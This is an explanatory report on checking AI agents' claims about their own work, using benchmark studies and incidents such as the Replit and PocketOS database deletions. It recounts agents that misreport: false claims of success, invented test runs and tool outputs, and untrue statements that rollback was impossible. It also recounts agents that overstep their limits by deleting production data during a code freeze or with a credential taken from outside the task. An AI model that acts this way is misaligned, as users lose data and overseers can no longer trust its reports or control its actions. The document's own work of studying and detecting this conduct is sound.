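# Verifying AI systems' claims about their own state, reversibility and test results

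## What AI agents claim about their work, and what counts as a check

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as shell commands or database calls, over several steps. Companies use agents to write and deploy software, answer customers, book travel and keep records. When an agent finishes a job, it usually writes a short report of what it did, and a person or another program acts on that report. Yang, He and colleagues observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) that few developers follow every step of a long task. The report therefore often becomes the main record of what changed. Some of these reports are false, and a reader who has only the report has little basis for telling which.

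### A refund, step by step

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent whose closing message says "your refund of $245 has been processed" when no such refund was made. The details that follow are invented, based on that message.

A customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken and asks for a refund. The software around the model, known as the harness, gives the model the customer's message, the company's refund policy and a list of tools: look up an order, issue a refund, send an email. The model only produces text and has no direct access to the company's database. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request such as `issue_refund(order=1182, amount=245)`. The harness detects the request, runs the matching function and adds the function's reply to the model's input. The model then produces more text, and the cycle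 repeats until it writes a closing message to the customer.

The transcript is the record of the messages, tool calls and tool outputs. The model wrote the messages and tool calls, the refund function returned the reply, and the harness put them together in order. The environment state, which is separate from the transcript, is the actual condition of the files, databases and services the agent acts on. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates the difference with a flight booking. The agent may report that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

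Suppose the refund function returned "queued, needs supervisor approval", and the agent told the customer that the refund had gone through. The agent's message is a completion claim, a statement that the task or a step of it is done. It is also a false success, because the environment state contradicts it. In Advani's data, the share of failed runs with a false success ranges from 3% to about 76%, depending on the setting.

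### Three kinds of claim

"The refund is processed" is a claim about state. For it to be true, the company's refunds table must contain the refund, and the payment provider must have a record that $245 is on its way. Anyone with read access can check both records. They also need to check that the refund is correct, because the agent's closing message could look fine even if it had refunded the wrong order or issued the same refund twice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, compares the final database with a target state, so a refund to the wrong customer counts as a failure whatever the agent wrote.

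Suppose next that a supervisor has doubts about the refund and the agent answers, "this can be undone". No database record can make this claim about reversibility true, because it concerns what would happen if somebody tried to undo the refund. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The party that acted must already have the authority to restore that state without another person stepping in. Finally, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

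The refund probably fails two of these. The company knows what its books looked like before, but getting money back from a customer's bank account normally requires the customer's or the bank's cooperation, and the customer may have spent it. The company could charge the card again, but that would be compensation, a further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent of the earlier state. The difference matters to a customer who sees two unexplained entries on a statement. Waghmare and Sufi warn that the existence of a refund or delete command does not show that the consequences have a limit.

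To check a claim that an action can be reversed, a reviewer needs a backup or version history to show that the earlier state still exists, access settings to show who has the authority to restore it, and delivery records to show what reached outsiders. The effect on outsiders is the hardest to check, because nobody can list everyone who read a message. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences instead of by the command, because reverting a local file does not retract a software release and cancelling a tool call does not remove data that someone has already copied.

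The third kind of claim comes from software work. Suppose the refund function itself had a fault, and a coding agent repaired it and reported "all tests pass". This means only that a particular set of tests, run against a particular version of the code, finished without a failure. Programs return an exit code when they stop, by convention zero for success, so a second party can re-run the tests on the delivered version and read the exit code. The instructions for an AI judge in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) require that re-run. They add that passing tests do not mean a finished task, because the tests may be weak or may miss the required behaviour. Yang and colleagues describe a real test pass that had little bearing on what the user wanted to know. A rebuilt plugin passed a standalone start-up test in 19 milliseconds against a mock client, a stand-in for the real service. The agent told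 the user that the plugin should start normally, but when the user tried it immediately afterwards, it hung.

### How a claim goes wrong

Agents often make claims about their work without checking it. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, contains six unsupported final reports from its building tasks. In four of them, the agent claims that its code works, although it never ran the final version of the code or of the code path the claim covers.

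In other cases the agent checked but misread the result. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection created four new to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, but the directory listing showed 10. Another agent ran a code checker, filtered the output down to a summary line of files checked and fixes applied, and announced "All clean". That line showed only that the check had run, and a later run found a formatting error.

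A claim can also rest on outdated information. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix to a live service and reported it "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result was for an older version of the code, and the new build had not started. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a general pattern in which an agent's "done" can be accurate about the text in front of the model but false about the repository.

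Some claims are invented. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, traces a flight booking step by step. The agent clicked the Pay button, and the browser tool returned an instruction to take a snapshot to see the changes. The agent waited instead, then reported a dialog box confirming the payment. No such dialog appeared in the tool output, and the next snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked once more, took no snapshot, and reported a reservation page that it had not observed either. It then entered two flights in a real calendar and told the user that the booking was complete. The agent had both failed to check and invented results, and its calendar entries recorded an unconfirmed booking as data that somebody else might rely on.

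Real cases do not always fit these categories neatly. Yang and colleagues use a different scheme, and 69% of their 339 coded claims fall under overstated success. In many of their examples, the agent had checked something, but not the thing it claimed. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". The pull request it was meant to update remained unchanged. The 69% figure is subject to selection bias because the collection contains only claims that a user challenged and the agent then admitted were wrong. Errors that users could easily notice are therefore probably overrepresented.

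A false claim is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and makes it in order to mislead. The agent with the outdated health check had a real result that seemed to support its claim. Baek and colleagues report a more suspicious case, in which an agent noted in its reasoning that it would be unable to attach an employee handbook to an email, then two steps later sent the email saying the handbook was attached. The transcript does not show whether the agent was being deceitful or failed to carry the fact forward. The difference doesn't matter for most checks, such as looking at the attachment field, which is empty either way. Motive starts to matter when the agent can change the evidence, because an agent that aims to mislead has a reason to falsify it along with the report.

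### What makes a check independent

A check is independent of an agent when neither its evidence nor its verdict passes through that agent. This depends on who produces the evidence, who can alter it, and who gives the verdict. The first two criteria follow *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), in which the trustworthiness of a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. For the refund, the answers might be as follows.

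| Evidence that the refund is processed | Who produces it | Who can alter it | Who gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing message | The model | The model | The model |
| "Success" status that the agent files at the end | The model, through a tool call | The model | The model |
| Reply of the refund function in the transcript | The function | The company, and the agent if it can write to the log | A person or a second model reading the transcript |
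| Row in the refunds table | The function | Anyone with write access, perhaps including the agent | A fixed database query |
| Payment provider's ledger | The provider | The provider | A fixed query, or an accountant |

The filed status is the easiest of these to mistake for hard evidence, because it is stored in a database. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated personal apps, agents end a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a supervisor's database. That field is still a self-report, so Advani is right to treat it as the agent's claim and take the truth from separate programmatic tests. The refunds table is better evidence, but only if the agent cannot mark a row as processed when no money has moved. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark of customer-service work, uses a workable division of labour. One software layer executes the tool calls and keeps the business records, and a separate outcome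 checker evaluates the final business state.

Whether evidence is independent also depends on who is being checked. Zhao counts the agent and the team that runs it as a single party under audit. A company's own table is independent evidence when the company is checking its agent, but a customer checking the company needs something like a bank statement. Safety-critical engineering goes further and grades independence in levels.

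The third question, about the verdict, is easy to get wrong with an LLM judge, a language model asked to decide whether another model's work succeeded. If the judge reads only the agent's account, all its evidence comes from the agent, even though a different model gives the verdict. The judge instructions in *Grounded but Not Immune* try to prevent this by telling the judge to disregard any stated outcome or sign-off, including assurances that an expert has reviewed the work, and to inspect files, database rows and test output directly.

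Zhao adds that the decision rule should be set before anyone opens the records. The claim "A person approves every external email" is too loose to test. Zhao's rewritten version covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, under a numbered policy, and names three logs, each with a different writer. A reviewer can then judge the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. The undecidable verdict should be used more often. If a server log is lost in a migration, for example, an approval may be missing from the records even though someone gave it.

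An agent's log of its own actions cannot, by itself, show that the agent recorded everything it did. Suppose an agent issues two proper refunds and logs both. Now suppose it also issues a third, to the wrong account, and leaves that one out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so no rule based only on the log can correctly determine in both whether all the refunds were proper. This is a simplified version of Zhao's proof, and it makes the claim that all refunds were proper much harder to support than to contradict. One authentic record of an improper refund can refute the claim, but supporting it takes a record that is kept by someone other than the agent and would have shown an improper refund if there had been one.

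### What a report is worth

An agent's own word still carries some information, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(claim if true) / P(claim if false)

Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how often the agent makes the claim when the claim is true divided by how often it does so when the claim is false.

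In an invented example, an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs and reports "done" in 98% of its successes and 60% of its failures. Out of 1,000 runs, 800 succeed and 784 of those end in "done", while 200 fail and 120 of those also end in "done". So 784 of the 904 "done" reports are true, or about 87%. Multiplying the prior odds of 4 to 1 by the likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.60, or about 1.63, gives the same answer, with posterior odds of about 6.5 to 1. A "done" report therefore raises the probability of success from 80% to about 87%, and about one such report in eight is still wrong.

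With the same numbers, a report of failure is far more informative than a report of success. The agent does not say "done" in 16 of its successes and 80 of its failures, so only about 17% of runs without a "done" are successes. Real reports seem to show a similar pattern. In *AgentSWE*, the record contradicted none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion, while all nine unsupported reports were claims of completion. With only 21 reports, however, an error rate as high as 13% would still produce no contradictions one time in twenty.

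Some claims carry no information. Two of the agent designs that Advani examined in AppWorld wrote "success" every time they filed a status, whatever had happened. Once such an agent has filed a status, the word "success" has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it should not change the reader's estimate of whether the task succeeded.

An independent check helps more because its ratio can be much larger. If, to use invented numbers again, a query of the payment ledger finds the refund in 99% of the runs where it happened and wrongly shows one in 1% of the runs where it didn't, the ratio is 99, and the same 80% prior rises to about 99.7%.

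Asking more agents is a poor substitute. Three reports of "done", each with a ratio of 1.63, would raise the probability from 80% to about 95%, but only if their errors are independent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a case in which agreement added no independent evidence because everything that agreed came from the same failed attempt. If the three reports share an origin like this, the second and third each have a ratio of 1, and the probability stays at the 87% reached after the first.

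To get the 98% and the 60%, someone has to take a sample of runs, look up what actually happened in each one, and count the results. The reports alone aren't enough to calculate either figure.

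## Case reports and transcript reviews of false claims

The best-known cases of agents making false reports come from public accounts by users who lost data, or thought they had. Nobody counted the runs that went well, so these cases don't provide the percentages needed to apply Bayes' rule. They do show in detail what false claims look like in practice, who believed them and what evidence contradicted them.

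### Replit, July 2025

Replit's browser-based agent writes, runs and hosts software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software community SaaStr, spent about 100 hours building an app with it and posted his progress on X. Within a few days he was disputing the agent's claims about tests, state and reversibility.

The complaint about tests came first. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes a post from 17 July, the eighth day, in which Lemkin complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports and, worst of all, "lying about our unit test". A unit test checks one small piece of a program. The quoted post includes no test output, so a reader can't tell whether the agent invented a result, ran the test on made-up data or misread a real failure. A log of the commands would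 show no test run in the first case, a pass on invented inputs in the second, and a failure followed by a claim of success in the third.

On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live database despite a code freeze, his instruction to change nothing without his permission. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reproduces parts of the exchange that followed. When Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the entire database during the freeze, it said it had, and put the loss at records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

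The agent then told Lemkin the loss was permanent. Replit has a rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier saved version. According to Lemkin's post, quoted in ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*, the agent said that rollback did not work for databases and that it had destroyed every version of this one. Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and it worked. Fortune (2025) describes him as recovering the data manually, which may only mean that he started the rollback himself.

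Most of this story rests on one user's posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central event. He wrote on 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the production database, in a post that NDTV (2025) reproduces. The Stack reports that he also said Replit keeps backups and offers a one-click restore of a whole project. Masad had access to the company's systems and no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing failure, so the deletion and the false rollback claim are both fairly secure. Nothing he says in these accounts supports the disputed test reports. He also promised a postmortem, a written investigation of the incident, which could be stronger evidence than the screenshots.

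Masad also offered a partial explanation for the rollback claim, saying the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Without those docs, an agent could easily give a confident wrong answer about a product feature. Their absence is a worse explanation for the other half of the claim, that every version of the database was gone. That half was about the state of the environment, and looking at the list of saved versions would have tested it.

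Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database, because he would have found that it was wrong. This is hard to reconcile with Masad's statement. Perhaps Lemkin meant that the live data was gone but the database could always be recovered. If so, the agent overstated the damage when it admitted that it had "destroyed all production data".

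The overstatement is unusual, because reports of failure are normally the ones to trust, as they were in *AgentSWE*. The Replit agent, however, falsely reported that recovery was impossible. A user who believed it would have started rebuilding months of work by hand when a usable copy could be restored with one click. The Stack treats the affair as a social media storm and faults Lemkin for accepting the agent's word about rollback. That is a little harsh, since he did eventually try it, but the practical point is right. The agent's word was poor evidence of whether rollback would work, much weaker than the result of trying it.

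### Gemini CLI, July 2025

A few days later Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the security company Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's open-source command-line coding agent. He was using it on a folder of his own coding projects, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which relays a Mashable report. Gupta later deleted his original post, but Vanlightly had read the transcript and describes the sequence of events in *Remediation*.

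Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files into a new subfolder. The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. It moved the files, one command at a time, to a place that did not exist. It then listed the contents of the old folder, saw no files there, and declared this stage complete. When Gupta noticed that everything was gone and asked the agent to reverse the change, it could not find the files.

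Moving files can destroy them. On common operating systems, if the destination of a move is not an existing folder, the command can treat the destination as a new name for the file. Suppose an agent moves `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt`, in that order, to `archive`, which does not exist. The first command renames `a.txt` to `archive`. The second renames `b.txt` to `archive` and can overwrite the first file, and the third then overwrites the second. This leaves one file, `archive`, with the contents of `c.txt`, possibly without any command returning an error. Something like this may have happened to Gupta's files, since Vanlightly writes that the moves deleted them one by one.

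The agent did check its work by listing the source folder, which was empty. The folder would have been empty whether the files had moved successfully or overwritten one another, so the listing had a likelihood ratio of 1 between those two outcomes. Listing the destination would have distinguished them, because it would have shown either the files or no such folder. An agent can therefore run a check, read the up-to-date result correctly, and still have no evidence for its claim.

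It is less certain why the agent missed the first failure. In its apology, quoted in the online discussion of Gupta's post *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, the agent said the folder command "likely failed silently". If so, the command returned no error, and part of the fault lies with the shell or the harness. If the command did return an error and the model ignored it, the fault lies with the model. The command's raw output would settle the question, but the agent's explanation can't, and the word "likely" suggests that it was a guess.

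Vanlightly argues that an agent that is wrong about the state of the files will plan the repair from the same false beliefs, and may do more damage. He would therefore leave recovery to separate systems, such as logs written before each operation and read-only backups, with people involved where necessary. That seems sensible even for agents that seldom make this mistake, since repair is needed only when the agent has already gone wrong.

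### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 it was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account, written about 30 hours later.

The agent was working in the staging environment, a test version of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. In a file unrelated to the task, it found an access token that Crane's company had created for adding and removing web domains. It used the token to send Railway a single request, which deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held the production database. Crane writes that Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same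 volume, so they were deleted too.

In this case the agent appears to have acted on an unchecked claim of its own, and no person acted on a false report. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments used the same volume. Reviewing the final report is too late to prevent this kind of error, so something has to check the claim before the command runs. For instance, a service could look up what the volume is attached to and refuse the deletion if that includes production.

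We do not have to rely on the agent's word for what it did. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the request included a valid token and that Railway's interface executed it. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, but Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest access available. Each account favours its author's company, and Crane had already contacted lawyers.

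Then there is the question of whether the data was gone. The agent called the deletion of a database volume the "most destructive, irreversible action possible". For two days almost everybody involved had reason to agree with it:

- Crane believed that his newest recoverable backup was three months old. He restored it and spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.
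- Railway's documentation, as Crane quotes it, stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.
- A Railway employee had told another customer, who asked about a volume deleted on 13 April, that deletion by this route was immediate and permanent. The exchange is in a forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026).
- More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

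Railway then recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced this on Sunday 26 April, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a post from him dated 27 April. Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, agree that the restoration took about 30 minutes once they were in contact.

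Railway probably recovered all or nearly all of the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware says "apparently in full", but neither mentions a record count or any other comparison with the lost database. Crane's own behaviour is better evidence. He had attacked Railway in a long post and had every reason to complain about any missing bookings, yet he wrote that the company had recovered the data and that he had always loved its service. Someone may still have had to reconcile the recovered database with the bookings that customers had meanwhile rebuilt on the old copy, which could have been laborious.

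The source of the recovered data is harder to establish. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who have not set up backups. He also says that the old interface the agent used made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. He does not say which copy Railway restored. Leib presents the disaster backups as the explanation and quotes Cooper, who mentions both user backups and disaster backups. A reply with no visible author refers to "a snapshot" in a Railway forum thread started by docrocket-mad (2026), *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. These accounts suggest that the data came from a copy that Railway held and the deletion had not erased, but they do not establish which one.

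The lesson of the case depends on which copy Railway restored. If it was an ordinary backup that the dashboard had only stopped showing, the dashboard gave Crane false information about his data, and he had no better source. If it was the copy at the other site, a separate safeguard saved the company, and the dashboard may have been right about the ordinary backups.

The forum thread also shows that the PocketOS rescue is weak evidence that other deletions can be reversed. The user who started it had lost production data through a command run inside the database, had read about PocketOS, and asked Railway for the same help. The reply was that Railway's safeguard applied to deleted volumes. This volume was intact and only its contents were gone, so Railway had nothing to restore. Two Railway customers could each report "the production database is deleted" within weeks of each other, and Railway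 could reverse only one of the deletions. Abdelwahab explains that Railway has since changed its interface so that volume deletions take effect after 48 hours.

### What the confessions are worth

All three agents produced apologies, which made headlines. The Replit agent wrote that it "panicked instead of thinking" and, when prompted, rated the disaster 95 out of 100. Gemini CLI wrote of its "gross incompetence". The agent at PocketOS listed the rules it had broken, and Crane presented the list as the agent "on the record, in writing".

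These statements are self-reports, and their tone doesn't make them more reliable than "done". The model writes them afterwards from the text in its context, including the transcript and the user's question. Lemkin's question already mentioned the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze, so an agent inclined to agree with its user only needed to confirm them. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes a similar point about the PocketOS agent, noting that such systems build sentences from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far, and that earlier studies found agents telling users what would please them.

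A confession can still be useful, because parts of it refer to things that left a trace, and a reviewer can check those parts one at a time. For PocketOS, the check might go as follows.

| Statement in the confession | What could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|
| It deleted the volume without being asked | The user's messages and the tool call |
| It had instructions against destructive commands | The instructions that Cursor and PocketOS gave the model |
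| It did not read Railway's documentation first | The list of pages and files the agent opened |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Any reasoning text the harness saved before the call |
| It acted in order to fix the credential mismatch | The same reasoning text, and only in part |

The first row is well supported because Railway confirms the call and Crane says he never asked for a deletion. For the second row, Crane reports that the rules the agent quoted match Cursor's published wording and his own project's rules. The last two rows concern what caused the action. Even a saved line of reasoning such as "this is only staging" would show what the model wrote before the call, but not necessarily why it made the call.

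The same division applies to the Replit case. Fortune reports that the agent blamed the deletion on panic in response to empty queries. A database log could show whether queries came back empty just before the deletion, but not whether the agent panicked. Controlled experiments are needed to test whether a model has any reliable access to the causes of its own behaviour, and an apology written under accusation is among the weakest evidence on that question.

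### Reviews of many transcripts

Many false claims never become news because someone caught them early or they did no visible harm, but the models' developers see some of them. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which describes the models' tests and known weaknesses, includes several examples from Mythos 5. In one, the model reported a software release as healthy without verifying it sufficiently. In another, it described work as tested end to end when it was not, and in a third, it presented a finding as the result of a test it had not run.

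The third example is the easiest to catch. Running a test takes a tool call, so if the harness records every call and the transcript contains none for that test, the finding is unsupported. "Tested end to end" is harder to check, because a reviewer has to know where the process begins and ends and then find one run that covers all of it. Ten passing tests of ten separate parts would not be enough. Support for the claim that the release was healthy is a matter of degree, since the model may have checked something and somebody has to decide how much checking is enough. A developer has little to gain from inventing faults in its own product, so the examples are good evidence that a recent and very capable model still makes such claims. However, they were chosen as illustrations and don't show how often it makes them.

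Researchers outside the companies have reviewed larger sets of transcripts. In April 2025 Transluce, a research laboratory, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about an OpenAI reasoning model. Transluce collected more than 1,000 conversations between o3 and either human testers or an automated questioner, then searched them for odd behaviour. In 71 cases o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop, although it had no laptop and, in these tests, no tool for running code. When a tester pointed out that a supposedly verified prime number was not prime, o3 claimed it had miscopied the number from its terminal.

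A claim like this is unusually easy to check, because the list of tools given to the model shows that it is false, without anyone having to inspect a database or repeat the work. Seventy-one in a little over 1,000 is about 7%, but that figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary users met fabrication, because the testers were looking for it and pressed the model when they found it. The model is also now well over a year old. Transluce suggested several possible causes, including that the model had no access to its own reasoning from earlier turns and so had to invent an account of how it had reached an answer. A collection of conversations can make such a cause plausible, but testing it would require giving the model its earlier reasoning and seeing whether the invented accounts stopped.

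The AI Village, a public project run by AI Digest, comes closer to showing agents at work, because it gives several agents their own computers and email accounts and sets them open-ended goals. When its organisers reviewed emails that the agents had sent to charities and journalists in 2025, they found many false statements about what the agents had done or achieved. A charity that receives such an email has no transcript and no access to the system, so it is less able to check the claims than Lemkin, who could press the rollback button, or Crane, who could question his host. A correction can follow, but the recipient cannot unread the first email, as Vanlightly remarks of misdirected email.

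Estimating a rate for ordinary use requires data from ordinary traffic, which the developers hold. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, deception had fallen from 4.8% of responses with o3 to 2.1% with GPT-5's reasoning mode. Unlike counts from incident reports, these figures are shares of a known total. But they are not rates of false success, because deception in a chat covers more than claims about finished work, and an agent can wrongly report success without being deceptive.

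An automated monitor's errors also matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a monitor catches 80% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If it flags 2.1% of all responses, the true rate of deception is about 1.4%. Of 210 flags in 10,000 responses, about 111 would be correct and 99 would be mistakes. With nearly half the flags wrong, a modest change in the monitor between evaluations of two models could look like a difference between the models. To rule that out, somebody has to check a sample of flagged and unflagged responses against evidence that neither the model nor the monitor produced.

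## Experiments that compare claims of completion with the recorded state

By building the test environment themselves, researchers can get a complete count of runs and a trustworthy result for each, which incident reports lack. In a simulated airline or shop, they know what the database contained before the agent started and what it should contain at the end.

### The common design

In the broken coffee machine example, the researchers load a small database of orders and specify the target state, which is one refund of $245 on order 1182 and no other change. A second language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a short program compares the database with the target, as in τ-bench. The researchers separately classify the agent's last message as a claim of success, an admission of failure or unclear, and then compare the two results.

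Researchers can find the state partway through a run by replaying the run in a fresh copy of the environment. They execute the same tool calls in the same order up to the moment in question, then read the state. This works in a simulation, but replaying a refund through a real bank would pay it a second time.

This design produces two easily confused percentages. The first is the share of failed runs in which the agent claimed success, and the second is the share of success claims that were false. Someone deciding whether to believe a "done" message needs the second, but the headline figure is often the first.

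### Customer-service agents

Advani used public runs from the leaderboard of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The newer benchmark simulates customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The collection holds 9,876 runs by agents built on eight recent models, of which 8,146 succeeded and 1,730 failed.

Advani sorted the failed runs by searching each closing message for claims of completion, such as "has been processed", and admissions of failure, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human agent". A failed run counted as a false success only if its closing message contained a phrase from the first set and none from the second. This gave 616 false successes (36% of failures), 753 honest failures (44%) and 361 ambiguous cases (21%). Phrase matching is crude, but a person who read 100 of the runs labelled as false successes agreed with 92 of the labels.

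The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Advani read that reasoning and found that it mostly explained why the action should have worked and did not check whether it had. This shows that written reasoning doesn't always prevent false claims, but one model on one benchmark can't show that reasoning makes them more likely.

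The type of task made an even larger difference. False successes were 45% of failures in the airline domain and about 47% in retail, but only 3% (15 of 442) in telecom. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer holds the phone and can see whether it works. If the agent wrongly says that mobile data is working again, the customer can contradict it. This suggests that a second party who can see the state independently discourages false claims, but Advani treats this only as a hypothesis. Only one domain has this setup, it had only 15 false successes, and it differs from the other domains in other ways too.

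The wording of the labels may confound the comparison, because it suits refunds and bookings better than phone repairs. It can't explain the whole gap, because even if every ambiguous telecom failure were really a false success, the false-success share would rise only to 21%. The tasks themselves could still explain the gap, since an agent that can't fix a phone may more often need to hand the customer to a human, which counts as an honest failure.

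### How many of the claims are false

Advani did not count the claims made in successful runs. If all 8,146 successful runs ended with a clear claim of success, there would be 8,762 clear claims, of which 616 were false and about 93% were true. That percentage is an upper limit, because any successful run that ended without a clear claim would lower it. Under the same assumption, about 7% of clear claims were false, much lower than the 36% reported for failures, because most runs succeeded.

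Including the telecom runs makes this result look better. The airline and retail domains alone had 601 false successes and 4,538 successful runs, so at most 88% of clear claims in those domains were true.

A high share of false claims among failures can also occur when most claims of success are false. Advani's second data set comes from AppWorld, where the claim is the status that the agent files, so nobody has to interpret a closing message. Its models are GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all from 2024 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The agents failed most of their tasks, and they filed "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs that had a filed status. The two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure filed 2,014 "success" statuses, of which 1,425 (71%) were false. That percentage is about ten times the minimum in the τ²-bench data, although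 the share of failures with a false claim is only about twice as high.

### Robots that declare the job done

In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested much newer agents on physical tasks. They connected Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, to robot arms, mostly in simulation. The 30 tasks include solving the Tower of Hanoi, standing up a chain of dominoes and inserting a graphics card. Each agent tried every task through 13 interfaces that offer different commands, such as small gripper movements or whole operations like "pick".

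An episode ends when the agent declares completion, gives up, or runs out of turns or time. Reaching the goal does not end it, so the agent has to judge for itself when it has finished. A separate program then uses the recorded positions of the objects to check whether the task succeeded, and the agent never sees the result.

Claude Code declared completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes and Codex in 70.9%. Of all their completion claims, 26.0% and 21.8% were false.

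| Agents and tasks | Share of failures with a claim of success | Share of success claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Advani, τ²-bench, all three domains | 36% | at least 7% |
| Advani, τ²-bench, airline and retail | 47% | at least 12% |
| Advani, AppWorld (models from 2024 or earlier) | 76% | 71% |
| Bai and colleagues, Claude Code | 82% | 26% |
| Bai and colleagues, Codex | 71% | 22% |

With 390 episodes per agent, the robot figures imply that Claude Code succeeded in 273 and claimed success in all of them. It failed in the other 117 and claimed success in 96 of those, or 82%. A claim of success was therefore about 1.2 times as likely after a success as after a failure (a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.82), and it raises the probability of success only from 70% to 74%. For Codex the ratio is about 1.4, and the probability rises from 72% to 78%. However, every episode that ended without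 a claim was a failure.

The same experiment shows why the share of failures that include a false claim is a bad measure for comparing agents. In one comparison, Claude Code either issued one action at a time or wrote short programs that could check the scene as they ran. When it wrote programs, its false claims fell from 27 to 19, but its failures fell proportionally more, from 38 to 22 out of 90 episodes, so the share of failures with a false claim rose from 71.1% to 86.4%. Perhaps the programs eliminated the obvious failures and left the ones that are hard to notice.

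Bai and colleagues also tried to reduce false claims by checking individual actions. After each grasp or placement, the software measured whether the action had worked and told the agent. The agent made false claims in 14 of 16 failures (87.5%) without these checks, 13 of 16 (81.2%) with them, and 15 of 20 (75.0%) when the software also retried failed actions, so the number of false claims hardly changed. A robot can put every domino exactly where the agent wanted it and still leave a gap too wide for the chain to fall, so the software also has to check whether the goal was met.

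### Reports made during the task

Agents also report progress during a run, and software often acts on those reports. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveyed 17 widely used frameworks for building agents and found that 13 rely on a signal from the model to decide whether to continue or stop. The signal need not be an explicit claim. OpenHands, a coding product the paper examined, records a run as "finished" when the agent replies with text but no tool call, so an agent that stops only to comment on its progress can be recorded as finished without having said so.

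To test such reports, Wang and colleagues added one instruction to the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, requiring the model to end every message to the customer with a tag for the current stage (gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed). They found the true stage by replaying the conversation up to that point, before looking at the model's tag. Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of tasks usually left the tag out, so the results below concern those that mostly supplied it.

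GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right more than 90% of the time before they had changed anything and 87% to 89% of the time after completion, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. Most of their errors were out-of-date reports. For instance, a model that had already changed a setting still reported that it was ready to act. Among the five models that did worst in the middle of the task, only 10% to 18% of their wrong tags at that stage claimed completion too early.

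Newer models have nearly the opposite problem:

| Model | Correct while partly done | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 48% |

When the three newer models gave a wrong tag after completion, it always named an earlier stage, so they were under-reporting their progress. The GPT-6 Astra figures depend on lenient scoring. The model wrapped all its replies in a data format that the strict scoring program rejected, so it would otherwise score zero throughout.

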